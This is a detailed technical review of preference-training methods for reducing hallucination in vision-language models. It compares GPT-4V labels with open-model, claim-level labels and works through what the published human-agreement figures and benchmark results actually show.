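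GPT-4 then paraphrased both the original and the corrected description three times, so that its phrasing would appear in both and not just in the preferred one. Zhao and colleagues found that training on pairs with mismatched styles made MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, repeat itself. At $\beta = 0.1$, only 26% of the four-word sequences in its descriptions were distinct, compared with 90% when both descriptions in a pair had the same style and 98% before training. The dataset has 6,000 pairs of descriptions and about 10,000 question-and-answer pairs derived from them.

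The results look very different on yes/no questions and in free description. In the table, the POPE figures are for randomly chosen absent objects, and the last column is the share of sentences that GPT-4 judged hallucinated in descriptions of 200 other Visual Genome images:

| Model | POPE accuracy | Share of "yes" answers | Hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 51.1% → 86.1% | 98.7% → 42.2% | 47.3% → 44.4% |
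| InstructBLIP 13B | 88.7% → 89.8% | 55.2% → 46.2% | 51.2% → 49.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 89.6% → 90.5% | 51.1% → 47.1% | 36.7% → 34.0% |

The paper's headline result is MiniGPT-4's gain of 35 points on POPE. But half of the objects in POPE's questions are present in the image, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%, and MiniGPT-4 originally answered yes almost every time. Its published precision implies that it accepted about 98% of the absent objects. After training it accepted 6%, but it also denied about 22% of the present objects, up from less than 1%.

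MiniGPT-4's improvement is real, since a model that said no more often without regard to the image would have stayed at 50%. But most of the gain probably comes from an ability that its tendency to answer yes had hidden. If MiniGPT-4 had become much better at recognizing what is in an image, its descriptions should have improved by far more than three points. The other two models did not have this tendency on this part of POPE, and each gained about one point. InstructBLIP gained six points on the hardest part, where the absent objects are ones that often appear with the objects in the picture, but its "yes" rate also fell there, from 69% to 55%.

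Later tests of the LLaVA 1.5 version gave conflicting results. Yu and colleagues found that HA-DPO reduced the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 39.9%. Yang and colleagues found a reduction from 55.7% to 54.0% on the same benchmark, and a slight increase in hallucination on AMBER. Li and colleagues found that the model's MMHal-Bench rating fell from 2.42 to 2.24 with HA-DPO. The test settings differ, but it is hard to see why that would matter so much. The effect of HA-DPO on free description remains uncertain.

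GPT-4 can also only compare a description with what the annotators wrote down, and a better language model would not fix this weakness. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, it accepts a sentence about people skiing down a snowy slope, then rejects a later sentence as hallucinated for saying that the slope is covered in snow and has trees behind it, because the annotations don't mention these things. It rejects the blue sky for the same reason. The corrected description leaves out the trees and the sky, so training discourages the model from mentioning them whether or not they are in the photograph. Extra facts written by people made GPT-4's checks noticeably more accurate, but Zhao and colleagues added them only to the evaluation images.

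### Labels for single sentences

More recent methods let GPT-4V see the image but ask it for something narrower than an overall score. For HSA-DPO, *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to label hallucinations sentence by sentence, with the type and severity of each. The team then trained an open model on these labels to detect hallucinations. This detector found errors in new responses, a second step rewrote them, and a version of DPO gave the severe errors more weight. The proprietary models were needed only to train the detector, which could then label as much data as the team wanted.

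In the figures Yang and colleagues compiled for LLaVA 1.5 13B, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination falls from 31.8% to 13.4% after HSA-DPO. The share of annotated objects that the model mentions also falls, from 51.9% to 47.3%. A labeler that flags too many correct sentences would have this effect.

Yang and colleagues developed OPA-DPO, a method that uses GPT-4V to correct the responses of the model being trained. GPT-4V receives the image, the prompt, the model's response and a reference response. It scores each sentence for the severity of any hallucination, identifies whether the error comes from misreading the image or from faulty language, and fixes it with as few changes as possible. This is close to what the RLHF-V annotators did by hand.

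Yang and colleagues argue that DPO has trouble learning from corrected responses because the model would almost never have written them itself. A small absolute rise in such a response's probability is a large rise relative to the reference model, so the log ratio in the DPO loss grows quickly and the weight on the pair drops toward zero. Learning then stops while the model is still unlikely to produce the corrected text. They tested this on 200 heavily revised responses and found that ordinary DPO barely changed their probability.

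To fix this, they briefly fine-tune the model on the corrected and reference responses before DPO, so that the corrections are no longer improbable, and use the fine-tuned model as the reference model. The loss also includes pairs in which the text is the same but one image has 30% of its pixels masked, which pushes the model to rely on the image.

With 4,800 samples, the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B were:

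| Version | AMBER, hallucination rate | AMBER, objects mentioned | Object HalBench, response-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Without the fine-tuning step | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Full OPA-DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

The fine-tuning step roughly halves both hallucination rates without further loss of coverage. The second and third rows use the same GPT-4V corrections, so the gain comes entirely from how the training uses them.

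The labels also come partly from open models, which wrote and ranked the reference responses. These are the preferred responses in the RLAIF-V dataset. OPA-DPO trains on them directly, and GPT-4V uses them as references when it corrects other responses. The method is good evidence that GPT-4V's corrections can be useful, but not that they are better than open-model labels, because it depends on both.

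### A labeler that hallucinates

One objection to relying on GPT-4V's labels is that GPT-4V hallucinates too. It invented objects in 67 of its 146 responses on MHumanEval (45.9%), so it seems a poor judge of whether an object is really in an image.

The figure is less damaging than it sounds because a single error counts against a whole response, so the rate can be high even when most claims are correct. For example, if every response made ten independent claims, each with a 94% chance of being true, 46% of responses would contain at least one error. This example doesn't estimate GPT-4V's accuracy, because real responses vary in length and their errors tend to cluster.

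Judging can also be easier than describing. A model describing a photograph has to decide what to mention, and in producing fluent text it can add things that usually appear in such scenes but are not in the photograph. A judge only has to check a specific claim. Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this. After OmniLMM was trained on its own claim-by-claim labels of its responses, the share of its MHumanEval responses with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, well below GPT-4V's rate. A model probably could not improve this much from its own labels if it judged no better than it described.

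This reply works better for some datasets than for others. HSA-DPO and OPA-DPO query GPT-4V about one sentence at a time. VLFeedback requests 12 scores on four whole responses in a single query, which is much harder than checking one claim. Changing the query also doesn't help when the labeler can't see the thing in question. GPT-4V got the clock example wrong even though the claim was very simple.

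A newer model would presumably see more in an image, but it would also judge descriptions differently. *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025) had three OpenAI models assess image descriptions. On a scale where 1 means no penalty for hallucination, GPT-4o-mini averaged about 0.85, GPT-4o 0.81 and GPT-5 0.46. These averages alone don't imply different preference labels, because a judge that was stricter by a constant amount would still rank pairs in the same order. But GPT-5's scores also formed several scattered clusters, which suggests that it applied different criteria, not just a higher standard. A team that replaces GPT-4V with a successor would need to check the new labels against human labels again.

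The argument that judging is easier than describing also weakens the case for using GPT-4V. If checking a single claim takes much less ability than writing a faithful description, a weaker model that anyone can download might check claims well enough.

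## The case for open-model labels

Open models judge whole responses poorly. When Yu and colleagues asked an open model for an overall score based on a long list of criteria, people accepted only 67% of the resulting pairs, compared with 97% of pairs from RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim method. The case for open labels is therefore that a modest model can label well if each question is simple enough. A team that runs the labeler on its own machines can also collect new labels whenever the model in training changes.

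### From response to label

Claim-level scoring in RLAIF-V starts with several responses from the model in training. A text-only language model receives the prompt and one response at a time and rewrites each fact as a self-contained sentence. It needs the prompt because short answers are often incomplete. For example, "red" becomes a checkable claim only when combined with "What color is the ball?" Under a second instruction, the model turns each sentence into a question without adding content. It keeps any negation, so "yes" always means the claim is true, even for a claim like "There is no cat." Yu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to generate about 2,000 examples of these steps, then trained the much smaller Llama 3 8B on them to do the same task.

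The labeler, a vision-language model, gets the image and one question at a time, each about a claim in the response. The procedure compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. For each claim where "no" is more likely, the response's score drops by one. Yu and colleagues kept at most two randomly chosen pairs of responses per prompt, which saved training time with little loss in performance, and then balanced the pairs for length.

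### A worked example with a missed error

In the photograph from the first section, two dogs are asleep on a rug, a red ball is under a table, and there is no cat. Suppose the model writes these two responses:

- **A:** "Two dogs are asleep on a rug. A red ball lies on the table."
- **B:** "Three dogs are asleep on a rug. A red ball lies under the table, and a cat sits by the window."

The labeler might give the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

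| Question | Response | Correct answer | P(yes) | P(no) | Counts against the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there two dogs? | A | Yes | 0.84 | 0.14 | No |
| Are there three dogs? | B | No | 0.31 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Are the dogs asleep? | Both | Yes | 0.91 | 0.07 | No |
| Are the dogs on a rug? | Both | Yes | 0.95 | 0.03 | No |
| Is the ball red? | Both | Yes | 0.96 | 0.02 | No |
| Does the ball lie on the table? | A | No | 0.57 | 0.40 | No (missed error) |
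| Does the ball lie under the table? | B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.36 | No |
| Does a cat sit by the window? | B | No | 0.05 | 0.93 | Yes |

A scores 0 and B scores −2, so A becomes the preferred response. That is the right order, since A has one error and B has two. But the labeler accepted both positions for the ball, and the procedure doesn't detect the contradiction because it asks each question separately. DPO then makes all of A more likely and all of B less likely. This trains the model correctly on the dogs and cats, but it also favors the incorrect "on the table" over the correct "under the table".

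The harm from pairs that favor wrong positions should largely cancel out if wrong positions are as common in rejected responses as in preferred ones. If responses with invented objects also tend to have more wrong positions, the pairs could even teach the model, on average, to avoid them. The harm accumulates only if the errors that the labeler misses are more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones.

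Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, object to ranking by error counts because the preferred response may still contain hallucinations, even ones the labeler has detected. They instead use a classifier to judge whether a response contains any hallucination. They prefer only responses that pass and reject only those that fail, so they drop prompts whose responses all pass or all fail. The classifier also receives the correct answer to each question, so the method needs datasets with known answers.

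The objection is sound, but the stricter rule makes little visible difference. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, Yu, Xu and colleagues report relative reductions in hallucination of 50.8% on MMHal-Bench and 79.5% on Object HalBench. The corresponding reductions for RLAIF-V are about 49% and 81%.

### What happened to the trained models

Yu and colleagues took prompts from seven public collections, which include everyday photographs, film stills, landmarks and images containing text. The four training rounds used 4,000 prompts each and at most 32,000 pairs in total, less than a tenth of the number in VLFeedback. In each round they trained on the new pairs for four passes, and the labeler stayed the same throughout.

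In one test, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a larger successor to LLaVA 1.5, labeled the responses of LLaVA 1.5 7B. In the other, OmniLMM 12B labeled its own responses, though the labeler was a version without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Test | LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B (its labeler) | OmniLMM 12B (self-labeled) | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level rate | 54.5% → 10.5% | 12.6% | 19.4% → 4.5% | 13.6% |
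| MHumanEval, response-level rate | 67.1% → 44.5% | 53.4% | 52.7% → 35.6% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, response-level rate | 63.5% → 32.3% | 34.4% | 36.5% → 32.3% | 28.1% |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 73.5% → 76.8% | 81.4% | 86.5% → 88.0% | 83.4% |
| MMStar, general ability | 33.3 → 35.4 | 51.6 | 39.7 → 40.9 | 50.4 |

The MHumanEval results are the most persuasive because people judged the responses. The number of responses with a hallucination fell from 98 to 65 out of 146 for LLaVA 1.5 and from 77 to 52 for OmniLMM. OmniLMM's gain on MMHal-Bench is much smaller, at four responses out of 96. Both trained models hallucinate less than GPT-4V on Object HalBench and MHumanEval, but GPT-4V remains better on MMHal-Bench and far better on MMStar.

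DPO training also produces a second judge, which needs no separate training. The log ratio $\rho(y)$ from the DPO loss measures how much training has raised a response's probability, so the trained model can generate several responses and return the one with the highest ratio. Yu and colleagues divide the ratio by the number of tokens because the undivided version favored short responses. Choosing the best of 16 responses lowered OmniLMM's MHumanEval rate further, from 35.6% to 29.5%. For LLaVA 1.5, choosing the best of 32 lowered it from 44.5% to 39.7%. This method requires generating many more responses per question.

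### How a student can hallucinate less than its labeler

After training, LLaVA 1.5 7B had lower hallucination rates than LLaVA-NeXT 34B on Object HalBench and MHumanEval. The smaller model could do better than the larger one because it was not trained to imitate it. The rates measure hallucination in what a model writes, and LLaVA-NeXT contributed only answers to yes/no questions to the training data.

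The good responses come from the student itself. Before training, 45.5% of its Object HalBench descriptions contained no hallucinated object. If four descriptions of an image were independent samples, at least one would be free of such errors 91% of the time. Real samples tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure is lower, but the labeler often has a better response to choose. Training makes such responses more common, and the next round starts from the improved model.

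The two models may also differ in how much they describe. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7B version of LLaVA-NeXT mentioned 63.1% of the annotated objects in AMBER's images, while LLaVA 1.5 7B mentioned 51.4%. If the 34B version is as thorough as the 7B version, it has more chances to make a mistake. The 34B version is still the stronger model on AMBER's yes/no questions and on MMStar.

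RLAIF-V lowered the student's hallucination rate without making it mention fewer objects. In the same tests, the share of LLaVA 1.5's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 16.4% after training, and the model still mentioned 51.4% of the objects.

### Why a model's own responses are useful

Different models make different mistakes, so labels for one model's responses may not help another. Yu and colleagues found that the released RLHF-V dataset contains no responses from LLaVA 1.5, and that about two-thirds of its responses came from Muffin and the original LLaVA. Across the eight question types in MMHal-Bench, they found almost no correlation between those two models' scores and LLaVA 1.5's (−0.09 and −0.08), while OmniLMM's correlation with LLaVA 1.5 was 0.81. The comparison is rough because it uses only eight data points, but it offers a plausible reason why human corrections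 might transfer poorly.

Yu, Xu and colleagues argue, as Yang and colleagues do in the OPA-DPO paper, that DPO teaches a model little from text it would almost never write. They reason that the exact solution behind DPO only rescales the probabilities that the reference model already assigns. If a human correction has a probability of one in a billion and training multiplies it by a thousand, the model will still almost never write it. The probability of a faithful response that the model already produces one time in ten can increase by much more.

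They also prove that, under their assumptions, a training step on an outside response does not reduce a hallucinated word's lead over correct words other than the one in that response. The proof doesn't cover that word, which is the one training is meant to promote, so it doesn't show that outside corrections fail.

Fresh labels are helpful but not essential. Pairs from OmniLMM's first round also reduced hallucination in LLaVA 1.5 and two early MiniCPM-V models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM. The labeler doesn't have to be open either, since OPA-DPO used GPT-4V to correct on-policy responses. But an open labeler lets a team repeat the process every round without paying for or depending on a proprietary service.

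### Can a model detect its own mistakes?

A model that labels its own descriptions may repeat the mistakes it made in writing them. If it writes that a ball is on the table because it can't detect the ball's position, it will probably also say yes when asked whether the ball is on the table. Its labels would then be least reliable for the errors it most needs to correct.

For open models, as for GPT-4V, checking a claim can be easier than writing a description. In an example from Han and colleagues, LLaVA 1.5 7B included a potted plant and a dining table that weren't there in its description of a living room, but answered no when asked directly whether each was present.

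Han and colleagues, who work separately from the RLAIF-V team, built a very similar method on this observation. LLaVA 1.5 7B wrote three responses to each prompt, then answered yes/no questions about the claims in them. The response with fewer "no" answers was preferred. This produced about 46,600 pairs for a single round of DPO. GPT-4 extracted the claims about attributes and relations, so the pipeline was not entirely open, but only LLaVA judged whether claims matched the image.

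To test the labels, the researchers checked 100 of the model's yes/no answers by hand:

| Type of claim | "No" answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | 94% | 97% |
| Attribute | 80% | 82% |
| Relation | 77% | 74% |

The middle column is label precision. The last column shows that about a quarter of the relation claims the model accepted were false. The model is good at judging whether it has invented an object but mediocre at judging where things are. Each percentage is based on a small number of answers, but the difference between objects and everything else is large.

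The results after training follow the same pattern. On Object HalBench, the response-level hallucination rate fell from 53.6% to 4.7%, lower than RLAIF-V achieved with a labeler almost five times the size of the student. On MMHal-Bench, which also covers counting and spatial relations, the rate fell only from 51.0% to 44.8%, compared with 32.3% for RLAIF-V. The two methods used different prompts and numbers of rounds, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labeler. Still, they are consistent with a larger labeler helping mainly with errors other than invented objects.

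Having the model label more kinds of error did not help. When Han and colleagues ranked image descriptions by attribute and relation claims as well as objects, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination rose from 12.5% to 15.2%. The extra labels apparently added more noise than information. The final model still failed to count oysters or read a book title. For a parking meter that charges 4 dollars an hour, the original model gave 4.20 and the trained one gave 7.23.

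Relations are a weakness even with a larger labeler. Han and colleagues found that accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions about relations fell from 73.9% for the original LLaVA 1.5 to 64.5% after self-labeling and to 51.4% after RLAIF-V. The self-labeled model answered no too often, rejecting more of the false relations but also many true ones. RLAIF-V's overall accuracy on AMBER was still higher because its gains on the existence of objects outweighed its loss on relations. LLaVA-RLHF, trained on human rankings, scored 51.5% on the same questions, so the problem is not limited to open-model labels.

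The evidence from OmniLMM is more mixed. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called RefoMB, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4V's, using a detailed, human-checked description of each image. On its 261 test prompts, OmniLMM's win rate for faithfulness rose from 45.4% to 54.8% after self-labeling. The rate fell from 33.9% to 32.1% for reading text, which fits the objection, but rose from 35.5% to 56.6% for reasoning about relations. These categories have only 28 and 38 prompts, respectively, and the relations category includes relations between people as well as positions. A stronger base model may have fewer blind spots, in which case self-labeling becomes more useful as models improve.

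### Later use and newer models

The most prominent later use of RLAIF-V is in MiniCPM, a series of small open models that can run on phones. OpenBMB's model card *MiniCPM V 4.6* lists RLAIF-V among the team's own projects, so this use is not independent adoption.

*MiniCPM-V* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 with and without RLAIF-V and found that the method reduced hallucination and raised the average score on 11 general benchmarks by 0.6 points. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) extended the method to video and used its claim checks to filter examples of long reasoning. The resulting 8B model had a response-level hallucination rate of 9.3% on Object HalBench, against 17.0% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) used RLAIF-V as the last training step for a model that processes live video and sound. The paper reports that the benefit carried over from still images to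 live video, but gives no figures.

The two newer models perform well, but neither report compares its model with a version trained without RLAIF-V. The reports show that the method can be used in training a modern model, but not how much the labels contributed to the results.

Independent results on newer models are weaker than those on LLaVA 1.5. When Han and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL 7B label its own responses, its hallucination rate fell from 15.1% to 11.5% on Object HalBench and from 39.6% to 36.5% on MMHal-Bench, where the drop amounts to three of 96 responses. The method mostly detects invented objects, so it helps less when a model rarely invents them.

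Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, used a stronger labeler for the same model. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, labeled responses from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and the team trained on the resulting preference data with four methods. They scored AMBER descriptions on a combination of faithfulness and the share of objects mentioned:

| Training method | AMBER description score | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
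|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 83.9% |
| Standard DPO | 77.7 | 71.8% |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9% |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 85.4% |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 85.4% |

No method improved both the descriptions and yes/no accuracy. Standard DPO slightly improved the descriptions but lowered yes/no accuracy by 12 points, and OPA-DPO did nearly the reverse. All the methods used the same labeler, so the differences in outcome came largely from the training method.

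Long and colleagues got better results by having the labeler check the images instead of the responses. Qwen3.6-27B judged whether each of 160 objects was present in each of 5,000 COCO photographs, for a total of 800,000 yes/no verdicts. GPT-5.5 helped draft the list of objects. People checked 30 random verdicts per object, and the team refined the question and drew a new sample until they found no errors, although 30 correct verdicts are still compatible with an error rate of several percent.

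The team used these verdicts to reward each part of a response for naming objects that are present and to penalize it for naming objects that are not. After this training, Qwen2.5-VL 7B mentioned 73.2% of AMBER's annotated objects, up from 64.0%, and its hallucination rate there barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 39.6% to 33.3%. When the same training used COCO's original human annotations, the model mentioned only 66.1% of the AMBER objects, and its MMHal-Bench rate was 34.4%. The open model's labels probably helped because they covered more kinds of object, so the training could reward true statements that could not be checked against the human annotations.

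## What the published agreement figures measure

People accepted GPT-4V's VLFeedback labels 83.1%, 76% or 92.3% of the time, depending on who ran the check and how. The figure for RLAIF-V's open-model labels is 96.7%, and Yu and colleagues conclude from this that their data is better than GPT-4V's. But people in these checks answered different questions about different pairs, and ties did not always count the same way.

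| Labels | Figure | What people judged | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback, 2023 check | 83.1% | Which response is better overall | 100 comparisons |
| VLFeedback, 2024 check | 76% | Which response is better overall | 200 comparisons |
| VLFeedback safety prompts, 2024 check | 71% | Which response is better overall | 200 comparisons |
| VLFeedback, RLAIF-V team's check | 92.3% | Whether the preferred response is at least as good | Not given |
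| RLAIF-V claim-level scoring, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | Same | Not given |
| RLAIF-V claim-level scoring, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | Same | Not given |
| Whole-response scoring by an open model | 66.7% | Same | Not given |
| HA-DPO, text-only GPT-4 | 88.8% | Whether a flagged sentence is really hallucinated | About 250 sentences |

### Three figures for GPT-4V

The 83.1% agreement figure comes from the Silkie paper. Li and colleagues gave three annotators the same guide as GPT-4V and had them compare the overall quality of two responses. A year later, for the expanded dataset, they repeated the check with six volunteers in two groups and also measured how often people agreed with each other. People agreed with GPT-4V 76% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. On the safety prompts, the figures were 71% and 69%, respectively.

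The drop from 83.1% to 76% may be due to chance. If each comparison counts as one observation, the 95% intervals are about 75% to 89% and 70% to 81%, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Several annotators judged each pair, so the true intervals are probably a little narrower.

The 83.1% figure also doesn't match any whole number of judgments out of 300, the total for three annotators and 100 comparisons; 249 would be 83.0% and 250 would be 83.3%. Some judgments are probably missing from the calculation, perhaps because an annotator couldn't choose between the responses. Leaving out undecided cases would make the figure higher than counting them as disagreements.

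Both of these checks measure more than hallucination. The annotators used the same three criteria as GPT-4V, so they may agree with it even when it gives a favorable label to a helpful response that contains a hallucination.

The 92.3% agreement figure comes from RLAIF-V, whose check counts ties in the labeler's favor. RLAIF-V doesn't specify which quality the evaluators compared. Since the project is about hallucination, they probably compared faithfulness, which is narrower than overall quality.

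Ties could explain the whole difference between 76% and 92.3%. Li and colleagues don't discuss pairs that a person considers equal when describing the 2024 check. If people considered 16% of the pairs equal, and one check counted these as disagreements while the other counted them as agreements, the two results would match.

The pairs also differ in difficulty. VLFeedback compares responses from 12 models whose average scores range from 2.35 to 4.70, so many pairs should have an obvious winner. Both responses in an RLAIF-V pair come from the same model and are much closer in quality. A score of 96.7% would be more impressive on these pairs than on VLFeedback's, but close pairs are also more likely to be ties, and the RLAIF-V check counts every tie as a success.

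In both datasets, people only check pairs where the labeler found a difference. If claim-level scoring finds two errors in each response, the pair never enters the dataset, even if one response actually has five. A high agreement figure therefore doesn't mean that the labeler can rank any two responses, because a labeler that finds few differences could get the same figure by being right about those.

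### What a coin would score

Counting ties as successes raises the score of a labeler that guesses. Let $t$ be the share of pairs in which the two responses are equally good. A random choice is always acceptable on those pairs and right half the time on the rest, so its score is

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

Chance agreement is 50% if there are no ties and 66.7% if a third of the pairs are ties. Whole-response scoring also has 66.7% agreement, so an open model may judge whole responses poorly or be unable to judge them at all.

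Yu and colleagues don't report how many ties their evaluators saw, but a separate check in the same paper shows how much the share can vary. They took 100 pairs of responses to each of two benchmarks, generated by six models, and compared GPT-4's grades within each pair. GPT-4 graded 34 pairs as ties on MMHal-Bench and 9 on RefoMB, which would put the chance level at 67% and 54.5%. An annotator then agreed with 85 of GPT-4's verdicts on MMHal-Bench and 96 on RefoMB. The 96% on RefoMB measures something different from the 96.7% for the training labels. It concerns the grading of a benchmark, where a tie is a verdict that the annotator can accept or reject.

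An earlier version of the RLAIF-V paper provides a better clue about the training labels. It includes a comparison of scoring rules that also appears in the current version, but with very different figures for label quality:

| Scoring rule | Earlier version, "pairwise accuracy" | Current version, "human agreement" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rejected claims | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Rejected claims as a share of all claims | 58.0% | 83.3% |

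The models trained with each rule have identical benchmark results in the two versions, so the labels were almost certainly the same and only the check changed. The agreement figures rose by 26.7 and 25.3 points. The simplest explanation is that the earlier check counted ties as failures and the current one counts them as successes. If so, people preferred the labeler's choice in 70% of pairs, saw no difference in about 27% and preferred the other response in about 3%.

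This is an inference, and the two checks probably used different samples, because a sample of 30 pairs could produce both of the current figures but not 58.0%. But if about a quarter of the pairs were ties, that would account for the change under both rules.

The figures for the second rule are lower because it scores a response by the proportion of its claims that are wrong. A response with two errors in ten claims scores better than one with a single error in four, although the first contains more hallucinations. Adding true claims can therefore make a less faithful response the preferred one.

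Given a tie share, one can estimate how often a labeler is right when there is a right answer. If $a$ is the published agreement, accuracy on the remaining pairs is $(a-t)/(1-t)$:

| Labels | No ties | A quarter are ties | A third are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-level, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| VLFeedback, GPT-4V | 92.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Claim-level, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
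| Whole-response scoring | 66.7% | 55.6% | 50.0% |

Claim-level scoring by LLaVA-NeXT does well under any of these assumptions. A labeler could reach 96.7% by guessing only if more than nine pairs in ten were ties, so lenient counting alone doesn't explain the high figure. Whole-response scoring is barely better than guessing if a quarter of the pairs are ties. The share of ties may differ between rows, and it is probably lower for VLFeedback because its responses come from such different models.

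If a quarter of the pairs are ties, the 96.7% figure also overstates how useful the pairs are for training, since training on a tied pair does not reduce hallucination.

### How many pairs the percentages need

Yu and colleagues don't give the number of pairs with their agreement figures. They repeat the 96.7% and 83.3% in the supplement to the conference version of the paper, again without the number of pairs.

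The percentages suggest a small sample, because all but one match a whole number of pairs out of 30: 29 (96.7%), 27 (90.0%), 25 (83.3%) and 20 (66.7%). The exception is VLFeedback's 92.3%, and the smallest multiple of 30 that produces it is 300, with 277 acceptable pairs. Either the team checked about 300 pairs from each set of labels, or VLFeedback's sample was a different size from the others, such as 26 pairs with 24 acceptable or 39 with 36 acceptable. These sizes are only inferred from rounding, but the conclusions one can draw depend heavily on which explanation is right.

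With 30 pairs, the 95% intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) are wide:

- **29 of 30 (96.7%):** 83% to 99%
- **27 of 30 (90.0%):** 74% to 97%
- **20 of 30 (66.7%):** 49% to 81%

A sample this small can't distinguish 96.7% from 92.3%, or even from 90.0%. The gap between 96.7% and 90.0% is two pairs, and if the two labelers were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 60% of the time. So the evidence would not show that LLaVA-NeXT's labels are more acceptable than OmniLMM's or GPT-4V's.

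With 300 pairs per set, the intervals for 96.7% and 92.3% would be 94% to 98% and 89% to 95%. These overlap slightly, but if the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 430 pairs from each dataset. Even then, the result would show only that evaluators accept more of the pairs in one dataset, and the datasets differ in difficulty and probably in how often ties occur.

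The agreement figures are good evidence that scoring individual claims works better than scoring whole responses, but weak evidence about how open models compare with GPT-4V. Claim-level scoring produced 29 acceptable pairs out of 30, while whole-response scoring produced 20 out of 30. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues also changed only the evaluation method, so both methods judged responses from the same source.

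### How far people can agree with a perfect labeler

A labeler that agrees with people 76% of the time may be right more often than that, because some of the disagreements are the person's mistakes. How often people agree with each other gives a rough idea of how common those mistakes are.

Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that each person finds it with probability $p$, and that people's errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

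$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.76 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.76)-1}}{2} \approx 0.86$$

Each person is then right about 86% of the time, so even a perfect labeler would agree with a person only about 86% of the time. GPT-4V agrees with people exactly as often as they agree with each other, so under these assumptions it is also right about 86% of the time.

The estimate is rough, because with 200 comparisons the interval around the human agreement rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 81% to 90%. Small changes in agreement also change the implied accuracy a lot. If the annotators in the 2023 check were also right 86% of the time, GPT-4V's 83.1% agreement with them would imply that GPT-4V was right 96% of the time.

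The 86% ceiling is another reason not to compare the 76% with RLAIF-V's figures of 92.3% and 96.7%. Both figures are above the ceiling, so they can't be agreement with one such person on the same kind of question. The ceiling would be higher if ties counted as successes, the question were easier, or several evaluators decided by majority vote. An evaluator who knows which response the labeler preferred, and only has to confirm that it is no worse, may also accept the label when unsure. Yu and colleagues don't say whether their evaluators could see the labels.

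The weakest assumption is that labelers make mistakes independently, since shared mistakes count as agreement. A small error near the end of a long response is easy for anyone to miss, and confident, detailed writing may impress both people and GPT-4V.

If one pair in ten misled every human judge in the same way, and errors on the other pairs were independent, people would have to judge 84% of those other pairs correctly to agree 76% of the time overall. Their accuracy across all pairs would then be 76%. If the same pairs also misled GPT-4V, its accuracy would be 76% too, ten points lower than the first estimate.

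But GPT-4V's errors might not overlap with people's. In the same example, a perfect labeler would also agree with a person 76% of the time, because that is how often the person is right. The two published figures therefore fit both a GPT-4V that is wrong about a quarter of the time and one that is never wrong. GPT-4V clearly does make errors, since it missed a wall clock that every annotator saw, but the agreement rates alone don't establish that.

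"Accuracy" may also not be the right word for overall quality. Two annotators can both read an image correctly and still disagree about whether to tolerate a small error in a helpful response. Some of the 24% disagreement is probably of this kind, and more careful annotation would not remove it. A check of faithfulness alone should have a clearer right answer, though trained annotators often disagree about that too.

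### The precision of HA-DPO's labels

For HA-DPO, Zhao and colleagues measured something closer to accuracy. They manually checked GPT-4's verdicts on about 250 sentences from descriptions of 20 images by MiniGPT-4, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. They did this once when GPT-4 had only the Visual Genome annotations and once when it also had extra facts that people had written about each image.

| Measure | Visual Genome annotations only | With added human facts |
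|---|---|---|
| Flagged sentences that really were hallucinated (label precision) | 88.8% | 97.8% |
| Hallucinated sentences that GPT-4 flagged | 89.4% | 92.3% |
| Accepted sentences that really were correct | 87.0% | 92.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 88.3% | 95.8% |

The training labels match the first condition, since only the evaluation images had the added facts. The relevant precision is therefore 88.8%, which means about one in nine of the sentences GPT-4 marked as hallucinated contained no hallucination. About one in eight of the sentences it accepted did contain one.

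The sample is small here too. If GPT-4 flagged about half of the sentences, the 95% interval for the 88.8% is roughly 82% to 93%. The true uncertainty is larger because three models described each image. If the annotations leave out the sky, GPT-4 may wrongly reject a sentence about it in all three descriptions. The improvement from the added facts is more certain than either figure alone because both conditions used the same images.

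The false alarms are also systematic, because GPT-4 rejects details that the annotations leave out, as in the skiing example. Annotators presumably leave out backgrounds more often than people or large objects, so the false alarms will tend to involve skies, trees and snow.

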